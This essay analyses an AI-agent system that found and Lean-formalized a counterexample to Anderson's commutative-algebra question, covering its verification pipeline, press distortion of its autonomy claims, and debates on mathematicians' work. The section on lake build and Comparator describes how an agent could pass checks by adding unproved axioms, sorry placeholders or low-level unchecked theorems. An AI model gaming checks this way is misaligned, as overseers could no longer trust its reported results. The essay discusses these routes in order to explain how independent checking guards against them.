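If a decreasing sequence of ideals has intersection zero, the ideals can't all contain N, so one of them has only series with constant term zero. That ideal lies inside N, and so inside every Mᵏ. R is therefore weakly quasi-complete. But S has a bad sequence of ideals, and adding N to each of them gives a sequence that shows R is not quasi-complete. This argument takes a few lines and doesn't need Jensen's theorem, so a formal statement without the word "Noetherian" would have left out all the difficulty of Anderson's question.

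### From Rethlas's verifier to Comparator

Rethlas's verifying agent made the first check, before Archon began. Ju and colleagues call a proof that passes this check a "candidate" proof. That is a fair description, since the verifier missed two small gaps in the proof for Anderson's problem and accepted a citation of the wrong theorem on the algebraic-groups question.

The next check was `lake build`, the command that compiles a whole Lean project. It reports an error wherever a proof step fails, but a missing proof marked `sorry` causes only a warning, and an added axiom causes neither. A project can therefore build without errors even with large parts of the proof unproved.

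For this reason, Archon's last phase includes a search for `sorry`, added axioms and "other escape hatches". Archon could have declared Jensen's theorem as an axiom in a few lines instead of proving it, and the rest of the project would have compiled. The result would have been as reliable as Jensen's paper if Archon had copied the theorem accurately. But leaving out one of Jensen's conditions might have made the axiom false, and Lean can prove any statement from a false axiom. Lean's developers warn in the manual that the software can't check whether new axioms are consistent.

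The search has weaknesses too. Archon was checking its own work, and a search for particular words can miss less obvious ways around the usual checks. For example, the Lean manual mentions programs that use low-level functions to add unchecked theorems.

The final computer check, Comparator, addresses these weaknesses. Henrik Böving developed it at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit behind Lean. Its documentation describes it as a "trustworthy judge" for Lean proofs. A user gives it the full project and a short file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator compiles the project in a sandbox, which limits what the project's code can do to the rest of the computer. It then compares the theorem and the definitions it uses with those in the short file, and checks which axioms the proof depends on. Users can also have a second kernel, nanoda, recheck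 the proof in case Lean's own kernel has a bug.

Lean lets a project define its own notation, so a theorem can look right while its symbols mean something unexpected. The short file imports only Mathlib, so someone reading the statement there doesn't have to worry about notation or definitions in Archon's 42 files.

Comparator was still fairly new when the team used it. In a November 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Böving noted that public users had not yet tested it rigorously. But a bug in Comparator would matter only if the project also had a hidden axiom or an altered statement, and anyone can look for those in the public code.

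### The thirty lines a person had to read

Ju and colleagues call the short file a "human-reviewed simplified specification" and print it in the last appendix of the revised version. It is about 30 lines long. Three lines import material from Mathlib, and another introduces R as a commutative local ring. The two definitions and the main theorem follow, each with a comment in English. The file ends with a `sorry`, a placeholder for the proof that the project is meant to supply.

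The specification avoids both slips described above because each definition uses `Antitone` and the theorem requires the ring to be Noetherian. It differs slightly from the paper's wording because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The code therefore also covers k = 0, where the condition always holds because M⁰ is the whole ring. Starting the sequence at A₀ instead of A₁ only changes the labels.

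A reviewer has to read the code itself, because Lean ignores comments and a correct comment can sit above a wrong definition. As Ju and colleagues say, this takes no knowledge of the proof or the rest of the project, but the reviewer does need to know some ring theory and understand symbols such as `⨅`. The reviewer also relies on Mathlib's definitions of ideals, local rings and Noetherian rings. A mistake in these is unlikely, because they are basic to the library's algebra and more than 770 people have contributed to the library.

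Nobody has to check the project's other definitions to trust the main theorem, because its statement doesn't mention them. For example, Archon had to define trivial generic formal fibres and the special subrings in Jensen's construction. If it had defined one of these wrongly and still completed the proof, the main theorem would still be true.

For the same reason, Comparator can't confirm that Archon formalized Rethlas's proof. Any Noetherian local ring that is weakly quasi-complete but not quasi-complete meets the specification, so a formal proof about Nagata's ring, the chatbot's example, would have passed too. Somebody has to compare the code with Rethlas's argument. Ju and colleagues make this easier with tables that match each step of the informal proof to a named piece of Lean code. The match looks close, down to the names T and Q for the cone's ring and its non-principal ideal. Somebody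 also has to check their statement that the project covers results from six papers, because a lemma named after Jensen might not match what Jensen proved.

The Lean check doesn't cover prose versions of the proof either. Jiang and colleagues describe the solution in their paper as "formalized and machine-verified", but Lean checked the code, not their condensed text, which contains a mistake about uncountable fields.

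### Who needed mathematical judgment

Ju and colleagues conclude that people were "primarily verifying the semantic correctness of statements", but also write that the operator of the Archon run needed "no mathematical judgment". These statements seem to conflict, because deciding whether a definition is the right one takes mathematical judgment.

The operator looked after the run and downloaded papers, while the reviewer compared the formal statement with Anderson's question. One person may have done both jobs, but only the reviewer's required mathematical training.

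The review probably took about five minutes, like those for the First Proof problems, because the specification is short. The team calls the specification "human-reviewed", not "human-written", so an agent may have drafted it for a person to approve.

A review at the end is compatible with "essentially no human intervention" if it changed nothing. If the reviewer had found a mistake and sent Archon back to correct it, that would have been an important intervention. The team reports no such correction, so the statement presumably passed the review.

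The abstract's phrase "essentially no human involvement" is a little harder to defend, because without the review, the team would have known that the project proved something, but not that it answered Anderson's question. "Essentially" can cover five minutes of reading, but the result depends more on that reading than on any hours someone might have spent watching the agents.

### Checking a proof without Lean

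Rethlas's answer to the algebraic-groups question has no Lean proof, so experts had to read the whole argument, and Brian Conrad checked it. The revised version includes corrections inside the proof under the heading "From Human Experts".

Two of the corrections concern the central lemma. After some reductions, Rethlas represents each one-parameter subgroup as a point on a grid. A finite group of symmetries, the *Weyl group*, acts on the grid and can move each point to exactly one point in a region called the *closed dominant chamber*. Two one-parameter subgroups are conjugate over k if the Weyl group can move their points to the same point in the chamber.

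Rethlas defined the chamber as a set of grid points, but the experts wrote that it should be a region of the real vector space in which the grid lies. They also corrected the faulty citation. To compare the two subgroups over a larger field, the proof required the chamber over k to fit with the chamber over that field. Rethlas cited the wrong theorem for this step, and the experts named another that works.

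These corrections left the strategy and the answer unchanged, but somebody had to know the subject well enough to see that a real published theorem didn't justify the step. The raw proof quotes five published results, and a careful reader has to look up each one and decide whether it applies. In a Lean proof, the kernel would have rejected the misapplied theorem. But formalizing this argument would probably be a large project, because it relies on a specialized theory of algebraic groups over imperfect fields.

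GPT-5.5 Pro's failed proof of the same result shows why such reading takes expertise. Its false step comes directly after a true and standard fact and is written just as fluently. The true fact is that adding p-th roots to a field k gives a larger field E with an equivalent *étale* topology, which roughly means that the well-behaved extensions of k and E match up. The false step is the claim that a certain set, which measures the obstruction to finding the required group element g, must therefore also be the same over k and E. But the group used to define this set can have more points over E than over k, so the two sets need not match.

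In the eight-problem paper, Jiang and colleagues report a Lean proof only for Anderson's problem. For the other seven, readers have to trust the "human experts" who verified the proofs or check the arguments themselves.

### Outside checks of the result

Jiang and colleagues thank Shiji Lyu, who is not a coauthor, for verifying the proof of Anderson's problem. They don't describe this as a check of the Lean code, so Lyu probably read the informal proof. Nobody outside the team appears to have published a check of the formalization.

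An outside check would still be useful and wouldn't require much mathematical work. Since the code is public, an outsider could compare the 30-line specification with the 2014 problem list and then run Comparator. Lyu's check and GPT-5.4 Pro's counterexample also support the negative answer to Anderson's question, and neither depends on Lean. The counterexample's proof is short enough for a commutative algebraist to check by hand.

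## How the claim was reported and how it would be graded

Reporters who covered the result in April 2026 had to rely on the preprint to learn what humans had contributed. Most quoted the same sentence from its conclusion, in which Ju and colleagues write that they "automatically formalized the proof with essentially no human intervention". Reporters usually kept the word "essentially" when quoting the claim but dropped it when paraphrasing.

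### How "essentially no" became "no"

By 12 April, eight days after the preprint appeared, the news-event database GDELT Cloud had an entry titled *Chinese AI solves decade-old math problem without human help* (2026). Bangkok Post published *Chinese AI solves decade-old maths problem in hours, with no human intervention* (2026) the next day. Both use "essentially" in the text but not in the headline.

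The Independent used three headlines, which the aggregator Newswav posted over about three hours on 13 April. The first was *Chinese AI cracks decade-old math problem without human oversight* (2026). A bullet-point summary followed, titled *AI in China cracks decade-old algebra problem without human intervention* (2026), and then the full story again as *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026).

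These headlines mean different things. "Without human intervention" drops the word "essentially" from the team's phrase. "Without human oversight" would mean that nobody was watching. The team never said that, and somebody did review the final theorem. "Without human input" is false, because people wrote the prompt and supplied papers.

The university's English news site carried the false claim. Peking University's *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026) is a copy of The Independent's story and credits the newspaper, but a reader could easily take it for the university's own account. The university was also better placed than any newspaper to know about the downloaded papers.

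The claim of autonomy was still circulating in July. The introduction to 甲子光年's *甲小姐对话董彬* (2026), an interview with Bin Dong in a Chinese technology outlet, calls the result China's first case of AI autonomously solving an open problem in mathematics. The interviewer wrote this, not Dong. The sentence uses the Chinese word *zìzhǔ* twice, once for the AI, where it means "autonomously", and once for the framework, where it means that the team built it themselves. The team did build the framework, but the language models inside it came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

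Some outlets were more careful. TechRadar's *'Essentially no human intervention'* kept the whole phrase in its headline. NDTV, which credited the South China Morning Post, reported that people had downloaded files the system couldn't get. The fullest account was Vozpópuli's *Chinese AI is no longer just answering prompts* (2026), which has a section on what "no human intervention" means and mentions the human-reviewed specification. Its headline is less accurate than its text, since Rethlas was answering a prompt.

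### Eighty hours to do what?

The preprint gives 80 hours as the running time of the formalization. The Independent reported it as the time the system took to solve the problem. TechRadar's headline says the AI solved the problem "in just 80 hours — and even proves it", which presents the proof as an addition to the solution.

As a total, 80 hours is nearly right, because the search took about 45 minutes and adds less than 1%. But readers got the wrong idea of how the time was spent, since nearly all of it came after Rethlas had answered the question. The 45-minute figure comes from the revised version, so the reporters may have had only the 80-hour figure to print. NDTV and Vozpópuli still attributed the 80 hours to the formalization.

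Ju and colleagues wrote that the person who looked after Archon needed "no mathematical judgment". In a more serious slip, TechRadar applied this to "the problem-solving process", and The Independent quoted it directly after its sentence about solving the conjecture. Both reports extended the claim to the search, where somebody may well have used judgment in telling Rethlas to look for a counterexample.

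The Independent also reported that "scientists observed" the system doing mathematical tasks "faster than any human". Those scientists were the team itself, and in their conclusion they compare the agent's speed with that of "an individual mathematician unfamiliar with the relevant literature". That is a much weaker claim, and they report no timed comparison with anyone.

### The $1,400 bill and other figures

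AcademicJobs, a university jobs and news site, put the cost at about $1,400 "in API usage", meaning payment for each call to a model. A table further down the page gives the same sum as "API Cost" and adds "Claude Code Max" in brackets, but that is a monthly subscription.

The figure doesn't match the preprint. Archon used about $100 worth of the subscriptions on Anderson's problem, while the team paid by the call for the two First Proof problems, which cost $1,200 and $750. These amounts exclude Rethlas's search, which ran on an OpenAI model. Vozpópuli gives the subscription details correctly.

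AcademicJobs also reported that a human blueprint "cut time 70%". That is roughly how much longer the branch without the blueprint took. In minutes, the saving from the blueprint was

(223 − 132) / 223 ≈ 41%.

It also applied only to the last three missing proofs, which a reader of AcademicJobs would not learn.

AcademicJobs' *PKU AI Disproves Anderson Conjecture* makes a better-supported claim, that Archon worked ten times faster than an expert. Ju and colleagues interviewed Mathlib contributors and estimated that an experienced formalizer writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate, 19,448 lines would take 78 to 130 working days. With eight-hour days, that is 8 to 13 times as long as Archon's 80 hours. But several agents could work at once, and the code falls short of Mathlib's standards, so an expert working more slowly might have written better code.

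### A counterexample reported as a solution

The Independent and TechRadar both reported that the AI had solved Anderson's conjecture, without mentioning that the answer to Anderson's question was no. Neither explicitly said that the AI had proved the conjecture true, but most people would understand "solved a conjecture" that way.

The team had made this mistake easy for a journalist in a hurry. In the first version of the preprint, they titled the first appendix "Mathematical Proof of Anderson's Conjecture" and opened it by promising a "proof of Anderson's conjecture". Further down, they described its main result as "a negative answer to Anderson's question".

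NDTV reported that the proof "disproved the initial assumption", and Vozpópuli explained the counterexample under its own heading. AcademicJobs also got this right, although its figures had problems.

### Reactions from outside the team

The German mathematics blog Mathlog, on ScienceBlogs (2026), also correctly described the result as a counterexample, and called it remarkable that a machine had found it. But the post credits the formal verification to the search engine Matlas instead of to Archon and Lean.

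The mix-up strengthened the first reader's comment, in which "Fluffy" asked whether the two computers knew each other and were confirming each other's work as a favour, or whether somebody was checking the second one. Another reader, Robert, called this worry *common cause failure*, in which one fault disables two systems that are supposed to monitor each other. Engineers guard against it by programming the two systems differently.

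The objection is a good one against Rethlas, whose generator and verifier both ran on GPT-5.4. It is much weaker against the finished result, because Archon ran on a different company's model and Lean's kernel is not a language model. To answer Fluffy's question, the kernel checks the second computer's proof, and a person checks that it proves the right theorem.

Vozpópuli reported a different doubt from unnamed mathematicians online, who pointed out that a question can stay open for a decade without many people having worked on it. TechRadar called the problem "relatively obscure" and presented this as making the achievement noteworthy, though obscurity is more naturally a reason to be less impressed.

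None of these April reports quotes a named mathematician from outside the team on the result. AcademicJobs wrote that "experts hail it" as a milestone, but named none. In May, a *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), gave Dong's work one sentence, as an example of translating a proof into Lean so that a computer can check it. It made no claim about the work's autonomy. Elsewhere in the feature, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt is relatively unimpressed by AI's results up to then and critical of the hype, but thinks the sceptics are wrong about its potential. Litt was speaking generally, not about Anderson's problem.

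TechRadar added that independent verification was "still pending" because no journal had reviewed the preprint. But anyone could download the Lean project and check it, so the lack of journal review mattered less than it would for most papers. The open questions were about the human role, and without the logs, a journal's referees would have had no better way to check that.

### Grading the result on a published scale

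Several groups have tried to replace words like "autonomous" with defined levels. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, has a scale whose highest level is Level 4, "AI as Research Associate". At this level, a person brings an idea, "or simply a well-posed question", and outlines a plan with goals, constraints and promising directions. The agent works out the details, then on its own repeatedly formalizes ideas, tries approaches, records what happened and updates its task list. The person reviews intermediate results, steers the work, checks that the outcome is correct and original, and decides whether to publish it.

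| Stage | Grade | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Level 4 | Rethlas received a question with some background and drew up its own plans | The prompt stated which answer to prove, and the number of earlier runs is unknown |
| Formalization | Level 4 | Archon planned, failed, changed its approach and finished | It had a complete informal proof to follow, and people supplied papers and perhaps tailored instructions |
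| Whole result | Level 4 | Both agents qualify, and the remaining tasks are ones the scale leaves to people | People chose the problem, reviewed the theorem and wrote the paper |

Even on the least favourable reading of the preprint, the solution would still earn the top grade, Level 4, which allows human steering. It would count as steering if somebody had rewritten Rethlas's prompt after a failed run, or had told Archon halfway through to follow the papers more closely.

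This also means the scale can't be used to test the team's claim. A project in which a mathematician corrected the agent every day could still reach Level 4, and *The Agentic Researcher* describes the outcome of such work as "Human-AI co-creation". The phrase "essentially no human intervention" would require a stricter standard, under which people may set up a run and read the result but not steer the agent in between.

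The search probably meets that standard. Nobody has reported a hint or correction during the run, and the main doubt is about what happened beforehand. The formalization also meets it if people did nothing but download papers once Archon had started. Fetching a paper that the agent has asked for is an intervention, but it doesn't steer the work, so "essentially" can cover it. The evidence is weaker for the formalization than for the search, because the run was a hundred times longer and gave people more opportunities to step in.

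The result as a whole does not count as autonomous research, because someone had to decide that the question was worth asking. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that choosing problems is "more a judgement call" and that people would keep making it for a while.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sets a stricter standard. In the same month as the headlines about Anderson's problem, it stated that there was no generally accepted case of AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow domains where discovery amounts to a computer search through a space fixed in advance. It distinguishes several kinds of autonomous discovery, including one in which the AI pursues what it finds interesting, whether or not people care. Rethlas did not do this, because people supplied both the question and the reason for asking it.

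The kinds also differ in how much mathematics the system starts with. An imagined "MathZero" is at one extreme, and would receive only the foundations and have to rediscover everything else. A system at the other extreme has access to all existing mathematics and has to go beyond what is known. Rethlas is close to this second extreme because it can search millions of statements and the web. It goes beyond what is known if its counterexample is new, and the team knows of no earlier one. The chatbot's answer is harder to classify because its ring was already known and only the link to Anderson's question was new. It should still count, since mathematicians often make discoveries about objects they have known for decades.

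### Correct, new and important

Autonomy is only one of the things to grade. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that a checked proof establishes only a formal result under stated assumptions. Other questions "require separate evidence": whether the result matches the intended mathematics, whether it is new, whether it matters and how much people contributed. The survey includes a reporting checklist and recommends that evaluators consider human intervention, resource use, reproducibility and how well a system generalizes.

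The preprint is strongest on matching the intended mathematics, because its specification is short. It gives good figures on resource use for Archon but few for Rethlas. Anyone can rerun the Lean check, but nobody outside the team has repeated the search or the formalization, so it is hard to know how reliably the agents could repeat the result. Readers have the team's statements about human intervention but no log to check them against.

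Significance gets the least attention in both the preprint and the press. The question was on a published list, so at least one specialist thought it worth asking. The counterexample settles it, which is a real result in a specialized area. A higher grade would call for evidence that algebraists are using the counterexample or changing their plans because of it, which a headline calling the problem "decade-old" does not provide.

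### How other projects described human help

In the same preprint, Ju and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's Aletheia "autonomously tackled" four Erdős problems. They cite the Google team's own paper, which has a more modest title, "Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini".

The "semi" refers to the part of the work done by humans. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia went through 700 open problems, searching the literature and checking candidate answers in ordinary language. Human experts then judged the remaining answers for correctness and novelty. Checking novelty mattered because an agent can solve an open problem without help and still find nothing new, and nine of the problems had already been solved in overlooked papers.

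Anderson's problem needed less screening by people because Lean did most of the correctness checking. Lean can't check whether a result is new, so that judgment still depended on people and the literature search. If screening by experts makes the Erdős project "semi-autonomous", the same label would fit the Anderson project as a whole, even if each agent ran alone.

But "semi-autonomous" is not a precise term either. Vasily Ilin used it in the title of a paper on the mathematical physics formalization, which one mathematician guided throughout. The term has therefore described both a project where experts sorted through finished answers and one where a person kept stepping in.

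Describing the human help works better than choosing an adjective for it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* attributes the answer to a famous geometry problem to "a straightforward query to a chatbot". Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the human contribution as telling the model not to give up. The team occasionally did something similar with Archon, telling it to persist with a missing proof. Both descriptions are simplified, but they tell the reader what a person did, and they are no longer than "without human input".

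Chi and colleagues' paper on the Manin constant gives more detail. It discloses both the human suggestion behind the first proof and the hint in the later prompt, so readers can judge whether the later run was autonomous.

Assigning credit is another way to describe the human role. Zhou (2026), in *The AI Era of Mathematics*, reports that in November Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a joint discovery with Claude. Dong's team did nearly the opposite, giving the agents almost all the credit for the proof in the text but listing sixteen human authors and neither agent on the revised preprint. The two are consistent, since the paper is about a framework that people built and tests that people ran. Still, the author list might have given a headline writer reason to doubt the phrase "without human input".

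## What the team said about freeing mathematicians from routine work

The idea that the agents could ease mathematicians' workload comes from the last sentence of the preprint's abstract, where Ju and colleagues write that informal and formal systems working together can "substantially reduce human effort". Peking University's copy of The Independent's story quotes from the same sentence. The team did not call this effort routine. They write that the Lean work went "beyond routine translation" because Archon had to fill gaps and find ways around missing parts of Mathlib.

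Seven months later, in November, *北大教授董彬：数学应走出数学，与AI共同进化* (张, 2026) reported an interview in which Bin Dong came closer to the popular version. He looked forward to mathematics that is no longer stuck in old theories and "mechanical details". Dong was talking about the future of the subject, whereas the preprint's claims about labour mostly concern checking and formalizing proofs.

### Whose work the preprint promised to reduce

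In their introduction, Ju and colleagues describe checking AI-written mathematics as a bottleneck. Experts have to read the proofs, and even they sometimes misjudge an argument. A Lean proof removes most of that reading. But much of this work exists only because AI systems such as Rethlas write proofs that need checking.

In their conclusion, Ju and colleagues write that Archon "greatly reduces human labor" in formalization, so that one or two people with mathematical training and almost no experience of Lean can manage a project. That is plausible for the Anderson run if people did little more than download papers and check the final statement. However, this is the least help Archon needs, and the team says the most useful help comes from formalization experts.

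They also liken guiding Archon to explaining a proof to a graduate student. A mathematician points out errors and hard steps, suggests references, and adds detail where the agent is stuck. The comparison captures the convenience, because the supervisor can write English instead of Lean. But although Archon keeps notes during a project, guiding it doesn't train a new mathematician, whereas a student who has a proof explained to them will need less help next time and may one day supervise others.

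The team ends the conclusion with its broadest claim, presenting the work as an example of how research "can be substantially automated using AI". In the abstract, they call it "human-AI collaborative mathematical research". These ambitions differ because automation reduces what people do, while collaboration may leave them just as busy with other tasks. The Anderson project is mainly an example of automation, as people contributed little to the argument after prompting Rethlas.

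### Testing the person-months estimate

Ju and colleagues compare Archon's code to "several person-months of expert effort". The arithmetic is sound, since writing that many lines would take 78 to 130 working days, or about four to six months. The weak point is the assumption that an expert would need as many lines.

Archon relies heavily on `have` statements, each of which states and proves an intermediate fact, much as a written proof does. A toy proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might look like this in that style:

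```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  have h1 : a + b = (m + m) + (n + n) := by rw [hm, hn]
  have h2 : (m + m) + (n + n) = (m + n) + (m + n) := by omega
  have h3 : a + b = (m + n) + (m + n) := by rw [h1, h2]
  exact ⟨m + n, h3⟩
```

An experienced Lean user would write:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
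    Even (a + b) :=
  ha.add hb
```

The short version uses Mathlib's theorem `Even.add`. Mathlib's naming pattern lets the user apply it by writing `.add` after the name of the first assumption. Archon's names don't consistently follow this pattern, which makes its lemmas harder to find and use.

Here the proof shrinks from six lines to one. A real project would save less, and nobody has measured the saving for this one, but even a moderate saving changes the estimate a good deal.

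| Length of an expert's version | Lines | Working days at 150–250 lines a day |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Archon's | 19,448 | 78–130 |
| Half | 9,724 | 39–65 |
| One third | 6,483 | 26–43 |

An expert might also have chosen a different proof. About 15,000 of Archon's lines deal with the construction behind Jensen's theorem, which the chatbot's counterexample doesn't need. Someone who only wanted a computer-checked answer to Anderson's question could have formalized that example instead. They would have had to prove Nagata's facts about the ring, so the time saved is hard to estimate. For scale, the rest of Archon's project comes to about 4,400 lines, or 18 to 30 days at the same rate.

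On the other hand, the material could have slowed an expert down, because Jensen's construction uses transfinite recursion and several papers' worth of specialized algebra. The daily rate is also a general estimate from interviews.

The comparison also leaves out the "non-trivial human effort" of bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards. Ju and colleagues don't estimate how many hours that takes. If the contributors they interviewed were thinking of code fit for Mathlib, a fair comparison would add those hours to Archon's total.

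In the November interview, Dong described a project to formalize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and said that the infrastructure for formalization was still weak and that reusable code would help with other theorems. Archon saved time by working around Krull domains, but this also meant that the project didn't need to develop a theory that others could have used. An expert might have taken longer and produced more reusable code.

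A mathematician was also unlikely to spend four to six months formalizing this counterexample. Usually a specialist reads the proof instead, as Shiji Lyu did, which probably takes hours or days for an argument of a few pages. The main benefit of Archon's formalization was therefore greater certainty about the result, rather than months of time saved.

### Dong's division of labour

Dong told 张 that mathematicians respond to AI in roughly three ways. Some still work out their main arguments by hand and use AI only to search the literature. Others accept AI as a tool but want it only to assist. Dong belongs to a third, more radical group who, in 张's paraphrase, want mathematicians to set the direction and make the broad judgments while AI does large amounts of laborious derivation.

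This goes well beyond the preprint's claim about formalization, because derivation includes finding proofs, which is a large part of what pure mathematicians do. Dong can give that work up calmly because he ranks proving theorems lowest of four abilities. The other three, in order of increasing difficulty and rarity, are posing problems, building theories and applying mathematics to real problems in other fields. Dong said that if mathematics only meant proving theorems, it would now be in serious danger, but he had never defined it that way.

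Many pure mathematicians would reject this ranking. People often build a theory because they need it to prove something, so the two abilities are hard to separate. Dong's view also reflects his background in applied mathematics. He told 甲子光年 that abstract algebra was his most painful undergraduate subject and that he barely passed it, so he might be especially glad to delegate work in commutative algebra.

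But Dong makes a serious argument for the ranking, which is that mathematicians know too little of one another's fields and may spend a career on one type of equation without learning that a useful method exists elsewhere. Rethlas's use of Jensen's theorem is a modest example of how AI could help, although that theorem came from a neighbouring part of the same field.

This division of work between people and AI may not last. In the July interview with 甲子光年, one section is headed with the claim that taste is not exclusive to humans, and Dong said he could see only six months ahead. If AI learns to choose good problems, "people set the direction" will describe a decision about who should be in charge rather than a difference in ability.

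### Conjectures in p-adic Hodge theory

In the revised preprint, Ju and colleagues describe a study that fits Dong's division better than Anderson's problem does. It concerns the p-adic Simpson correspondence, which translates between two kinds of geometric object over the p-adic numbers. The p-adic numbers are number systems built by completion, like the one in which −7 has a square root. To set up the correspondence, mathematicians choose a "lift" of the space they are studying, and they want to know when different lifts give the same result.

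People started with conjectures that the team calls "insightful but immature". Rethlas proved them and strengthened the statements by making the conditions more explicit and identifying assumptions the proofs didn't need. When it removed a key condition, it found counterexamples showing the condition was necessary. Jiahong Yu, who had suggested the problem, then evaluated the output.

Little of what Rethlas did here was routine. Mathematicians often come to understand a theorem by removing its assumptions one at a time and seeing what goes wrong. Deciding which assumptions a statement needs also takes some of the judgment that Dong assigns to people. People had the original ideas and assessed the results, but Rethlas did much of the work of turning a rough idea into a precise theorem.

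### Pharos and the work that follows a proof

In September 2026, Dong and colleagues released a proof found by Pharos, a larger system in which several agents work on different approaches and share the facts they have verified. The subject was *rational curves*, which one can trace out with a single variable t using fractions of polynomials. The unit circle is an example, because the point

((1 − t²)/(1 + t²), 2t/(1 + t²))

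moves around it as t varies, missing only one point.

In 1986, Yoichi Miyaoka and Shigefumi Mori published a criterion for finding rational curves. Let C be a curve in a smooth projective variety X, a space defined by polynomial equations. If the whole number K_X · C, which depends on the geometry of X along C, is negative, then every point of C lies on a rational curve in X. In the projective plane, for example, this number is −3d for a curve of degree d, and every point lies on a straight line, which is rational.

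The classical proof looks for ways to move C inside X while keeping one point fixed. If C can move in this way, it eventually breaks into pieces, and one of them is a rational curve. The possible movements form a space of dimension at least

−K_X · C − g · dim X,

where g is the genus of C, roughly its number of holes. If g is large, this bound can be negative and therefore useless. In characteristic p, however, one can replace C with a version that wraps around itself pᵐ times, using the map that raises coordinates to the p-th power. The bound becomes

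pᵐ(−K_X · C) − g · dim X,

which is positive once m is large enough. The proof then has to get back from characteristic p to ordinary complex geometry. According to 张, mathematicians had long hoped for a more direct route.

Pharos found one that stays in characteristic zero. It uses *jets*, which record a curve's position, direction, curvature and so on at a point, up to a chosen order. Liu says Pharos ran for 19 hours and 57 minutes with no human intervention. It verified 273 facts, and the final proof uses four of them.

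The run did work that people had already tried to do. Three mathematicians had spent many rounds guiding GPT-6 Astra Pro through the problem in its web interface without getting a solution. Expert hints still made Pharos faster. When it had them from the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, 42% less time than without them, although this comparison, like the test of Archon's blueprint, rests on one run of each kind.

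After the system accepted the proof, the mathematicians had to understand and rewrite it, develop the argument and check that it was correct. Neither Liu nor 张 reports how long this took. It may have been far less work than finding the proof by hand, but the 20-hour figure doesn't include it.

Liu describes the same pattern in two other projects. Rethlas's matroid counterexample disproved only the conjecture in its prompt. Cheng and Liu turned the construction into a general method, gave it a geometric interpretation and used it to refute a second conjecture, which Rethlas had not connected to its result. In the other project, Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch used Pharos on two geometry problems that Bosch suspected had a common framework. In an hour or less, Pharos wrote a manuscript unifying them. It also improved some of the bounds. The two mathematicians then spent several days simplifying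 and clarifying the proof with another AI model.

| Project | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson's question | Found a counterexample and formalized it | Chose the problem, reviewed the formal statement, rewrote the proof for readers |
| p-adic Hodge theory | Proved and sharpened conjectures, found counterexamples | Proposed the conjectures, evaluated the output |
| Matroid polynomials | Found one counterexample | Found the general method and its geometric meaning, refuted a second conjecture |
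| Rational curves | Found a direct proof | Understood, rewrote, developed and checked it |
| Two geometry problems | Wrote a common framework, improved bounds | Suggested looking for a framework, simplified the proof |

In all five projects, agents took over most of the search for a proof. People still did the work before and after the search, and the work after it could grow as agents produced more proofs. Liu writes that verification "has become the expensive step" because AI can generate papers much faster than people can referee them.

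### Checking, writing and building theories

One response is to automate the checking as well. In a test on proofs of First Proof problems, OSVerify, the stricter proof-checking agent used for the Manin constant, caught 58% of the invalid proofs while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the valid ones. Extra training raised the share it caught to only 62%, though the researchers deliberately used weak models, so current ones may do better. With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, which experts then had to confirm.

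The agents can also make checking harder. Rethlas has to quote the full statement of every outside theorem it cites. In the proof about algebraic groups, the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book, so it instead cited a related theorem from a freely available survey, which didn't cover the step. According to Liu, this caused the faulty citation that experts had to correct.

Liu lists other limitations that leave work for people. Rethlas follows one hypothesis at a time and rereads its whole draft in every round, so it is less suited to proofs with many interacting parts. Danus, the system that preceded Pharos, divides up the work, but its verifier sometimes accepts a false statement, and other agents may then build on it. The papers Danus writes skip too many steps and use unconventional notation, so experts can't read them quickly. Pharos has a better writing process, but Liu still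 lists clearer writing among the open problems.

The largest gap is in building new theories. Liu writes that current systems mostly combine known techniques, while admitting it is hard to define where known techniques end. Anderson's counterexample fits this description well. Pharos's framework for the two geometry problems is a partial exception, because the agent wrote the central definition after Bosch suggested that a common framework might exist.

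### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They were criticizing AI companies that use famous problems as benchmarks, not Dong's group, but their argument is also a serious objection to any promise to free mathematicians by having machines solve problems. If people gain understanding by working on a problem, a machine that solves it for them may deprive them of that understanding.

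Li Xinyi, a colleague of Dong's at the Beijing International Center for Mathematical Research, makes a similar argument in 虎嗅's *北大07级数学系校友：O/A两家做的事，在毁掉数学系的年轻人* (2026). He calls solved conjectures trophies and says their real value lies in the ideas and mathematicians that come from working on them. He worries about problems that AI has solved but nobody has understood. He also thinks the publicity could scare off students and persuade funders that human mathematicians are no longer necessary.

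The complaint about understanding mostly doesn't apply to Anderson's question, because Rethlas's argument is a few pages long and a specialist can follow it without reading any of the Lean code. The concern about training is harder to dismiss. The question came from a published list and several useful facts were already known, so it could have suited a doctoral student. A student who solved it would have learned a good deal about completions and formal fibres, even if the answer had little effect on the field.

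One reply, based on Dong's position, is that if the goal is to understand and use mathematics, getting proofs sooner leaves more time for both. The Pharos proof shows how this can work. It was meant to explain a known result more directly, and people had to understand it before they could develop it. Dong also thinks that studying an AI's reasoning can help explain human thinking, and that students can use AI to explore why a definition takes the form it does.

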